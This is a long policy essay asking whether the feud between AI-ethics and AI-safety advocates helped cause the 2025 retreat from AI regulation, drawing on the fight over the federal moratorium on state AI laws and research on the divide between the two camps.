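# Did the rivalry between AI rights and catastrophic-risk advocates cost both in the policy retreat of 2025?

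## The two agendas and the claim that their rivalry cost them both

In 2023 and 2024 many governments began to set limits on artificial intelligence (AI), but in 2025 many of them changed course. President Donald Trump revoked the main US order on AI in January, and a second order (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, by the AI policy writer Jakub Kraus (2025), describes a Paris summit that focused on investment, whereas earlier summits had focused on safety. The European Union (EU) withdrew a planned law on AI liability and later amended its AI Act in the name of simplification through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). In this policy retreat, governments repealed, delayed, narrowed or renamed AI safeguards and put growth and adoption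 first.

The people who had argued for the safeguards belonged to two camps that had spent years criticising each other. One explanation of the retreat is that this quarrel left both camps vulnerable when opposition to regulation grew.

### Two camps and their complaints

The rights agenda consists of policies against harms AI already does to people, such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair automated decisions. Its advocates, often called the AI ethics camp, came largely from civil rights work, privacy work and academic research on biased algorithms. The catastrophic-risk agenda consists of policies against large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as biological or cyber attacks and loss of human control. Its advocates, often called the AI safety camp, include technical researchers, some with close ties to the companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Many also belong to effective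 altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

The disagreement was already several years old when it became news in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who also wanted to limit AI's harms. They thought the letter gave speculative dangers the attention that existing harms needed.

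Bristow and colleagues collected each side's complaints about the other. Rights advocates said the case for extinction risk lacked evidence and came from a narrow, privileged group. They also said it suited technology companies, since an executive who warns about a runaway machine can avoid talking about wages, copyright or surveillance. They believed the other camp had more money and better access to government, and was drawing regulators away from present harms. Catastrophic-risk advocates answered that the rights camp dismissed the danger from future systems without argument and often with insults. In their view, working only on algorithmic bias might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Some of them denied that their camp had more resources.

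Much of the rivalry stems from one factual disagreement, about how likely people are to build AI agents they cannot control. People who think this likely want money and regulation directed there first, while those who think the chance negligible see that money as wasted and may begin to doubt the good faith of the people asking for it. Political differences widened the gap. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, noted that the labour, racial and environmental harms on the rights agenda overlap with the concerns of the American left, while many in the catastrophic-risk camp are closer to technology libertarians or national security hawks.

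Bristow and colleagues, however, call the picture of two opposing camps a caricature, since plenty of people hold views from both sides, and people on the left and on the right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously. In academic work, the two fields ignore each other far more often than they attack each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two sets of concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to build bridges, and 32 set out to discredit the other side. The study did not cover lobbying, or the open letters, press and social media where much of the public quarrel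 took place. Its finding still matters for the causal claim, because two groups that ignore each other will fail to form an alliance even without a rivalry.

### What each agenda held at the end of 2024

Governments had written parts of both agendas into the same documents. In the United States, the main one was President Joe Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training, security and test results of their most powerful models, with a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. It also ordered a study of how AI might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. A separate part on civil rights directed agencies to address discrimination by AI in criminal justice, public benefits,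 hiring and housing.

The international summits gave more attention to catastrophic risk. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration created no binding duties. It mentions human rights, fairness and bias, but its programme of work concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and their potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

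At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In a companion UK government announcement, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the most extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The companies' promises, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), were voluntary.

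The EU went further and passed a binding law. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) bans some practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, and places requirements on high-risk systems, meaning AI used where it can seriously affect safety or rights, as in hiring, policing or credit. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act adds rules on "systemic risk", which covers public health and security as well as fundamental rights. Hardly any of this applied yet. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives February 2025 as the start date for the bans and August 2026 for most of the Act.

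These dates do not fit a simple version of the rivalry claim well. The quarrel broke into the open in 2023, the same year as Biden's order, the Bletchley summit and the political agreement on the AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) dates to December. The rivalry evidently did not stop either agenda from gaining ground while governments were willing. A defender of the claim can answer that the quarrel did little harm until the opposition was organised. Arnold and Toner suggest that the rush of political interest after ChatGPT's release may have caught technology companies off guard, but that by August 2024 their lobbyists had arguably pulled ahead of regulation's advocates.

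### The claim in four premises

Arnold and Toner stated the claim in full some months before the retreat began. They wrote that the two camps, by attacking each other, were "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists". They proposed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons, including more expertise inside government, better methods for measuring AI systems, independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, and clear rules on liability. They also admitted that regulating AI over industry's objections was always going to be difficult.

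That was a warning about the future. As an explanation of what happened in 2025, the claim needs four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Both agendas lost ground in 2025.
2. The rivalry prevented the two camps from acting together.
3. Joint action would have changed decisions that governments took.
4. Other causes do not suffice to explain those decisions.

There is good evidence that both agendas lost ground, at least in the United States. Trump presented his AI Action Plan in Washington in July 2025. The next day, the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* that the "accelerationists", who want to develop and deploy AI as fast as possible, had "almost entirely displaced" both the experts on fairness and accountability and the researchers who warn of existential risk. She added that the two groups had often differed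 over priorities and tone, but both believed that AI needed guardrails.

Goldman's observation does not show why both camps fell out of favour. A government that objects to guardrails of any kind will drop both agendas whether or not their advocates are rivals. The observation therefore fits both the rivalry claim and the main competing explanations.

The premise about joint action and the premise about other causes overlap, because joint action could have changed a decision only if the other causes had not already settled it. But they need different evidence. Judging the first requires looking at what the advocates had to offer and who might have listened, while judging the second requires looking at how hard governments, companies and foreign competitors were pushing the other way.

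### Three ways the rivalry could have done damage

Arnold and Toner make the division argument, which is that fighting each other kept the two camps from forming the alliance that could have resisted the retreat. They advise the camps to cooperate.

According to the displacement argument, one agenda took attention, money or room in the rules from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the whole divide in similar terms, as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention and funding. Rights advocates have made this complaint most often. Displacement can explain why one agenda shrank while the other grew, but explaining why both shrank in the same year requires a further step. For instance, the winning agenda's gains may have been easy to reverse, and the losing agenda's supporters may then have had little reason to defend them.

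According to the association argument, being linked with the rights agenda made catastrophic-risk policy a partisan target, so a closer alliance would have hurt it more. Kraus reports that some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a polite cover for the left's social policies. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Kraus thinks this aversion may lead the Trump administration to distrust all talk of AI risk, even where only a small part of it touches on such subjects. The association argument addresses only half of the claim, because it doesn't explain why the rights agenda lost.

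Division and association cannot both be the main explanation for the retreat of 2025. If division did the damage, a joint campaign by the two camps would have saved some safeguards. If association did it, a joint campaign would have lost the catastrophic-risk camp whatever sympathy it still had among Republicans. Each explanation could hold in a different place, since an alliance that helps in one parliament may do harm in another. For any single decision, however, a closer alliance would on balance have either helped or harmed the catastrophic-risk agenda, and the two explanations imply opposite answers.

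### The competing causes

Kraus explains the retreat without appealing to the rivalry. He puts the Trump administration's influence first among the causes, followed by geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing commercial and practical success. The United States had led much of the earlier international work on AI risk, but under Trump it opposed regulation at home and abroad. Competition with China gave other governments, too, a reason to fear falling behind. Companies lobbied against rules, and rising revenues and useful products made their case more convincing. Kraus cites polls in which optimism about the benefits of AI products rose by ten points in both France and Germany between 2022 and 2024, and by four points in the United States.

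Kraus does not think the administration can explain everything. In late 2023, a year before Trump's election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, although it had proposed covering such models 18 months earlier. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was warning that the Act could kill the company. Commercial hopes, lobbying and national rivalry overlapped here, so nobody can weigh Kraus's four causes separately.

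His list does not refute the rivalry claim, since he may have left out a real cause. But for the claim to hold, the retreat must include at least one decision that the pressures he lists did not settle.

### What it means to say that the rivalry had a cost

A cost here is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rivalry. Comparing 2025 with 2024 measures the loss but does not show what caused it.

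The division argument also depends on what would have replaced the rivalry. If the two camps had only stopped criticising each other, they might have kept lobbying separately, much as most of their researchers wrote separately. For the argument to hold, they would have had to form a working coalition with common demands. Different funders and political allies may explain the lack of such a coalition as much as hostility does.

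Any harm from the rivalry should be sought in open decisions, meaning those close enough that organised advocacy could have changed the result. Suppose a committee of 15 legislators is voting on whether to repeal a rule that makes employers audit their hiring software. A rights group and a catastrophic-risk group both want to keep the rule, but they spend the session attacking each other's reasons for it. If the repeal passes by 8 votes to 7, and one of the eight had said beforehand that she would keep the rule if the experts could agree on it, the decision was open and the quarrel probably lost both groups the rule. Now suppose the groups quarrel just as bitterly, but the repeal passes by 13 to 2 because the majority party had promised it to voters. A joint campaign would have had to turn six members against their own party's promise, so the quarrel very likely did the groups no harm.

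The test would miss some of the damage if it were applied only to final votes. Arnold and Toner pointed out in August 2024 that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and that most had not advanced. If a coalition had helped to pass one of them, some safeguards would have been in a statute, which a president cannot revoke with a signature as Trump revoked Biden's order. The test therefore has to include decisions that were still open in 2023 and 2024. For those years too, anyone who blames the rivalry has to show that a bill could have passed despite industry lobbying and Republican opposition to regulation, and that the rivalry stopped it.

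## Divided advocacy and the fight over state AI laws

### The argument and its earlier versions

When Arnold and Toner made the division argument in August 2024, technology companies and investors were preparing to fight any controls, whichever camp asked for them. One venture capitalist's manifesto, popular in Silicon Valley, listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy". Arnold and Toner thought that an alliance of the two camps could be a powerful counterweight, because unlikely allies can have outsize influence in Washington. Their whole argument depends on this claim about unlikely allies, which they support by appealing to experience, without giving an example.

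Their six proposals for common ground were fairly specific:

- Government would build up its own expertise by raising public salaries, funding the responsible agencies properly and speeding up federal hiring.
- It would pay for research on measuring AI systems, because testers who improvise attacks on a model rarely produce results that anyone can reproduce.
- Independent auditors would check companies' products. Federal agencies could require certification for some of the AI they buy, and a public board could oversee the auditors, as one already does for financial audits.
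- A public body with powers of investigation would track AI incidents, as happens in aviation.
- Companies whose systems affect people's rights or safety would disclose information such as training data, internal test results and risk management practices.
- Developers of unreasonably risky or harmful AI would be liable for the damage it causes.

If the division argument is right, these are the sort of measure that a coalition might have won.

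The ethicist Wendell Wallach had given the warning earlier. In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, he wrote in the Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023) that a field that looks divided makes it easier for vested interests to dismiss ethics. He gave the example of Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator who had tweeted about ChatGPT that something was coming and "we aren't ready". AI researchers and ethicists told Murphy he had fallen for futuristic hype, and he replied that such criticism would stop people like him from joining the conversation. The episode shows how a quarrel could drive away a sympathetic politician, although Murphy stayed involved. In November 2025 he was still attacking the AI industry's hold on the White House, Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

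The journalist Shakeel Hashim, who counts himself in the catastrophic-risk camp, made a blunter version of the argument in 2024 in Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*. He suspected that some companies welcomed the infighting. Nick Clegg of Meta, for instance, was urging people to focus on current problems instead of speculative risks, and Hashim doubted that Meta cared much about those problems either. But Hashim also observed that the camps often united once there was a proposal to support, and that both had backed Biden's order and the EU AI Act. If so, the quarrel did the least harm when governments were deciding, though it may have done more earlier, when legislators were choosing what to draft.

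### How separate the researchers were

The best measurements of the split come from academic publishing. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. From 102,329 papers in the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They classified authors by the keywords in their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field. Short chains of co-authors between the fields were also rarer than chance would produce. Chains of five links or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

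They also found that a small number of people provide many of the links between the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, that share fell to zero, which they take as a sign of extreme fragility. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the top 100 removes the top 46 almost by definition, and the share also fell to zero in their randomised networks. With nobody removed, the networks with shuffled labels gave a figure of 52.9%. The change in the same-field share of collaborations is more telling. It rose from 83.1% to 85.8% without those 100 authors, a real but modest increase. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both fields in their work, so the fields were not sealed off from each other.

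These findings reveal little about lobbying. Few of the people who publish at machine learning conferences also negotiate with Senate staff, and the civil rights lawyers, union officials and former congressional aides who do hardly appear in the data. Signing a joint letter also requires much less agreement than writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation. The record of the camps' campaigns is better evidence of whether they could act together in politics.

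### What an alliance could have brought

Technology companies far outspent the advocates. In 2024 Hashim counted 30 lobbyists working on AI for Meta, and an IBM lobbyist said his company had about ten. Hashim also cited a Politico report that companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict rules on advanced AI. He acknowledged that safety groups were spending more than before, but thought it was still far less than the technology giants spent.

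The funding gap then grew. In June 2025 American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had backed with tens of millions of dollars, announced a seven-figure advertising campaign on a single provision, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. That August Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, reports that the committees meant to target politicians sceptical of AI. The catastrophic-risk camp raised serious election money only after the retreat of 2025. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht puts the spending in support of one losing New York candidate in 2026 at $19 million.

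So the two camps' combined budgets in 2023 or 2024 would not have matched industry's. An alliance's influence would have come from other sources, such as trade union members, the standing of civil rights organisations among Democrats, and the catastrophic-risk camp's contacts among people who worry about national security. In the summer of 2025 the two camps had a chance to find out how much influence these gave them.

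### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Because Congress had passed so little AI legislation, most American AI rules were state laws. In May 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a pause on state regulation. In 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz asked the Trump administration for some form of preemption, meaning a federal measure that overrides or blocks state laws. House Republicans went further than most of these companies had, writing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill without offering any federal rules in exchange. According to Obsolete, the advocacy group Public Citizen calculated that the ban would affect more than 200 state laws. The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote, and at least one Republican who voted for it, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she hadn't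 known it contained the ban.

Putting the ban in the budget bill greatly helped its supporters, because the Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 votes. But every provision has to affect the budget, so Ted Cruz tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband grants. A state that took any of the new money and enforced its AI laws would also risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion programme. Many insiders expected the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on whether provisions qualify, to throw the ban out, but in late June she let it stand. The ban's opponents then needed every Democrat and four Republicans to remove it.

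Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly already signed a letter asking their leader to drop the ban. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), Republican opponents valued the AI laws their own states had passed and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the ban. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) lists the signatories, who included the governors of conservative states such as Alabama, Idaho and Wyoming.

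Cruz tried to save the ban by winning over Blackburn. On Sunday 29 June the two agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of a performer's likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that Blackburn also hoped the deal would make Cruz more willing to advance her bill on children's safety online. But the exemptions covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a law written specifically to restrain AI might well fail that test. On Sunday night the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, published an analysis showing that the text might not do what Blackburn wanted. On Monday advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, while the right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly telephoned Blackburn's office.

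Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 at around 4:30 on Tuesday morning, and Cruz himself voted to delete the ban. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against it because he was opposing all amendments on principle, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*.

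The decision was closer than the lopsided result suggests. A few days earlier, a handful of Republican votes would have decided it. Once Blackburn turned against the measure, senators had no reason to go on record for a losing proposal that their own governors opposed. By the definition used here, this was an open decision, and the biggest technology companies lost it.

### Who defeated the ban

The rights and catastrophic-risk camps did work together against federal preemption. On 25 June about 140 organisations sent senators a joint letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the research institute Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder, Timnit Gebru, had been one of the fiercest critics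 of effective altruism's influence on AI. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), both active in the campaign for catastrophic-risk rules, signed too. The letter dealt mainly with discrimination, children and consumers, but it also warned of cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and of AI that helps to produce biological weapons. The signatories acknowledged that they would disagree about other parts of the bill but said they were united against preemption.

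ARI also ran a petition with Public Citizen and the campaign group Accountable Tech, which gathered more than 25,000 signatures in two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) describes how more than 50 civil rights organisations wrote their own letter about algorithmic discrimination. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter two years earlier, lobbied separately against the ban.

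The second premise of the rivalry claim, that the quarrel kept the camps from acting together, is therefore false for this decision. The camps still disagreed about which dangers come first, but having a common target was enough for them to cooperate.

Most accounts of the vote credit people outside the two camps, so the fact that the camps united and industry lost is weak evidence for the rest of the division argument. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes a "relentless campaign" by conservatives, including the Heritage Foundation, Republican governors and state legislators. Davis told viewers of Bannon's programme to demand that their senators reject an "AI amnesty", and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Thierer, who came up with the idea of the ban, thought Republican hostility to Big Tech made the difference. Mowshowitz, who worries mostly about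 catastrophic risk, concluded that the decisive opposition had essentially nothing to do with his main concerns.

That last judgement is slightly too strong. Greene wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and she threatened to oppose the whole bill if it came back to the House with the ban in it. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so this was a serious threat. But in the same post she also objected to taking away states' rights, and nobody can tell which reason mattered more to her.

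Child safety probably did more to defeat the ban than either camp's central concern. Woolf quotes Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher, who feared that the ban would undo a new state law protecting children and that the legislature could not meet to respond for two years. Blackburn had fought for such protections for years, and the Cruz compromise fell apart over whether it preserved them. The catastrophic-risk camp supplied few signatures, but one of its groups, Encode, helped run the child-safety campaign by leading a coalition with Common Sense Media, a children's media organisation. The coalition had 77 members when Common Sense Media (2025) announced it on 21 May, and more than 140 by 28 June, according to Encode AI (2025).

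If the rights and catastrophic-risk groups had spent June 2025 attacking each other, the ban would probably still have failed. Democrats would very likely have voted against it anyway, because Republicans had attached it to Trump's signature bill. The governors would still have defended their own laws, and Bannon and Davis would still have made their phone calls. The specialists' analysis of the compromise might have reached fewer offices on that crucial Monday, which could have mattered if Blackburn was wavering.

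Arnold and Toner were right that unlikely allies can beat a well-funded industry, but the least likely allies were Republican populists and governors. The fight was also a poor test of Arnold and Toner's six policies, because groups that want quite different laws can all oppose a measure that forbids all of those laws, but to pass a new law they must agree on what it contains and what to give up for it.

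### Preemption after the vote

In November 2025 supporters of preemption tried again, this time seeking to put a ban into the annual defence bill. More than 250 organisations opposed it in Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and the governors Gavin Newsom and Ron DeSantis among the opponents. Congress did not pass a ban. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous" would also lose some broadband money.

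The order left child-safety laws alone, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* suggests this may have been to appease conservative states. Those laws mattered most to many of the Republicans who had defeated the ban. The order did not spare laws against biased algorithms. It also needed no votes in Congress, so a coalition whose strength was persuading senators had little influence over it.

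Under pressure, Colorado replaced its law on high-risk AI, one of the rights agenda's main achievements in the states, with a weaker law based on notices to consumers in May 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law, but no court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after Trump's order, other states were increasingly legislating on AI despite his warning.

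The alliance faced its hardest test in June 2026, when Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had championed the ban in the House, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year and, in exchange, frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats rejected it, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, the two legislators introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covered independent audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, three of the subjects on Arnold and Toner's list, but barred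 states from adding their own obligations in those areas. By this time, people were divided more over how much state authority to give up for a federal law than over whether to focus on present or future harms.

Leicht thinks the catastrophic-risk camp made a mistake in June. It had joined an alliance of unions, child-safety groups and populists to defeat the ban, and that alliance is very good at blocking proposals. But most of its members would never accept preemption in return for rules on frontier models, so the safety groups could not explore such a deal even though the draft offered them real gains. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to school shootings and left out what the bill would do for safety. Leicht fears that other politicians will now hesitate to propose compromises. His complaint complicates the division argument because it implies that alliances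 have drawbacks too, since a group that commits itself to broad allies also takes on their red lines.

There is a reasonable defence of what the safety groups did. Leicht admits that he liked the draft, that it would probably never have passed, and that the groups deliberately bet that waiting would bring better terms. He also seems too pessimistic in seeing the populists as useful only for blocking. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had asked the president to test and approve powerful models before release.

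The terms improved in November, when Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. By early December it was one of three serious bills on frontier models, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none of them would override stronger state laws. But Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's new version, and only one of the three bills had any Republican backer. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, but a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate. Waiting has so far produced better bills but no federal law on frontier models.

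## Competition for attention and for room in the rules

### AI Now's version of the argument

Two years before rights and catastrophic-risk groups wrote to the Senate together, many rights advocates thought the other camp was taking attention that their own issues needed. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues in full that attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to those issues. AI Now is a research organisation that opposes the concentration of power in large technology companies, and it doubts that human-level AI is close. The complaint doesn't depend on that doubt. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the rights group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but still want the debate to concentrate on accountability.

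The AI Now Institute argues that in 2023 concern about human extinction often eclipsed the many harms that companies were already causing with AI. It says policymakers then put less effort into passing laws against those harms and enforcing existing ones. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, agreed in a London speech during that year's Bletchley summit that existential threats demanded action, but added that AI was already doing harm that felt existential to many people.

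AI Now also objects that most of the policy this concern produced was voluntary and led by industry. The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and a few months later it was working with Scale AI on evaluating models. In AI Now's view, these arrangements tied governments more closely to the companies and led officials to regulate at the industry's pace. When legislators proposed binding rules, the companies became less enthusiastic. California's SB 1047 would have required documentation and reviews from the developers of a narrow class of very large models. Much of the industry fought the bill, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

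The last part of the argument is that people who warn that AI could end humanity also publicize its power to investors and generals. According to AI Now, such warnings encouraged an arms race with China and narrowed the debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down, which left little room to discuss who controls it and who gets hurt.

### Why voluntary arrangements were easy to drop

If AI Now is right about what the attention produced, that helps explain why so little of it lasted. A company that breaks a voluntary promise usually risks only embarrassment rather than a legal penalty, and it risks even less once the government has stopped caring about the promise. A new administration also needs no legislative vote to redirect an institute that its predecessor set up without a statute. Voluntary arrangements have few defenders, too. A worker with a legal right to challenge an automated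 dismissal has something to lose from repeal, whereas hardly anyone outside the field knows whether a government institute tested a model before its release.

However, this explains why the arrangements were fragile, but not why governments had nothing stronger. SB 1047 is a problem for AI Now's argument, because the bill's supporters in the catastrophic-risk camp wanted a binding law and lost to the companies. The rights agenda's federal gains were not much more secure. AI Now praises Biden's order and his administration's rules on how agencies buy and use AI, but a new president could replace both. Even a statute gives only partial protection, as the EU showed when it later delayed its rules on high-risk systems. AI Now itself blames much of the retreat on the Trump administration and a shift to the right in European elections.

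### Evidence on distraction

The popular form of the complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
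2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take away from work on present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. As for politicians, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might not help prevent extinction.

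Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so its verdict is not neutral. The paper is most convincing on causes, since investment and alarm could easily rise together without either producing the other. Its argument about executives is less convincing. Their wealth explains why they get meetings with ministers, but a minister who believes the main danger lies in frontier models has an extra reason to consult the few companies that build them.

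Swoboda and colleagues also rely on evidence from 2023, when fear of extinction first reached a mass audience. Public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew that year, and foundations kept funding organisations that work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had awarded $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference in the second half of the year. The Bletchley summit fits the complaint better, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers and one with democracy, rights and fairness.

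These figures make it hard to believe that rights organisations suddenly lost money or public interest. But they cannot show how much those organisations would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. They also cover only a few months, and foundations often take longer than that to change their priorities.

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, at least for members of the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States; the second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain; and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Others read five about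 either its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

In the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential threats clearly had some effect, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If these headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the changes in those ratings, with p-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

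| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

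Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one clearly different from zero. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The paper's title slightly overstates these results, but a large distracting effect on ordinary readers looks unlikely. In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them.

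### From individuals to institutions

A defender of AI Now can accept all of this. The participants could rate every danger highly without giving anything up, but a committee with time for one AI bill has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. Officials and legislators also hear from advisers and lobbyists for months or years, which is much more exposure than reading five headlines. The displacement argument is about policymakers and funders, so it could be true even if a survey of the public came out exactly as Hoes and Gilardi's did.

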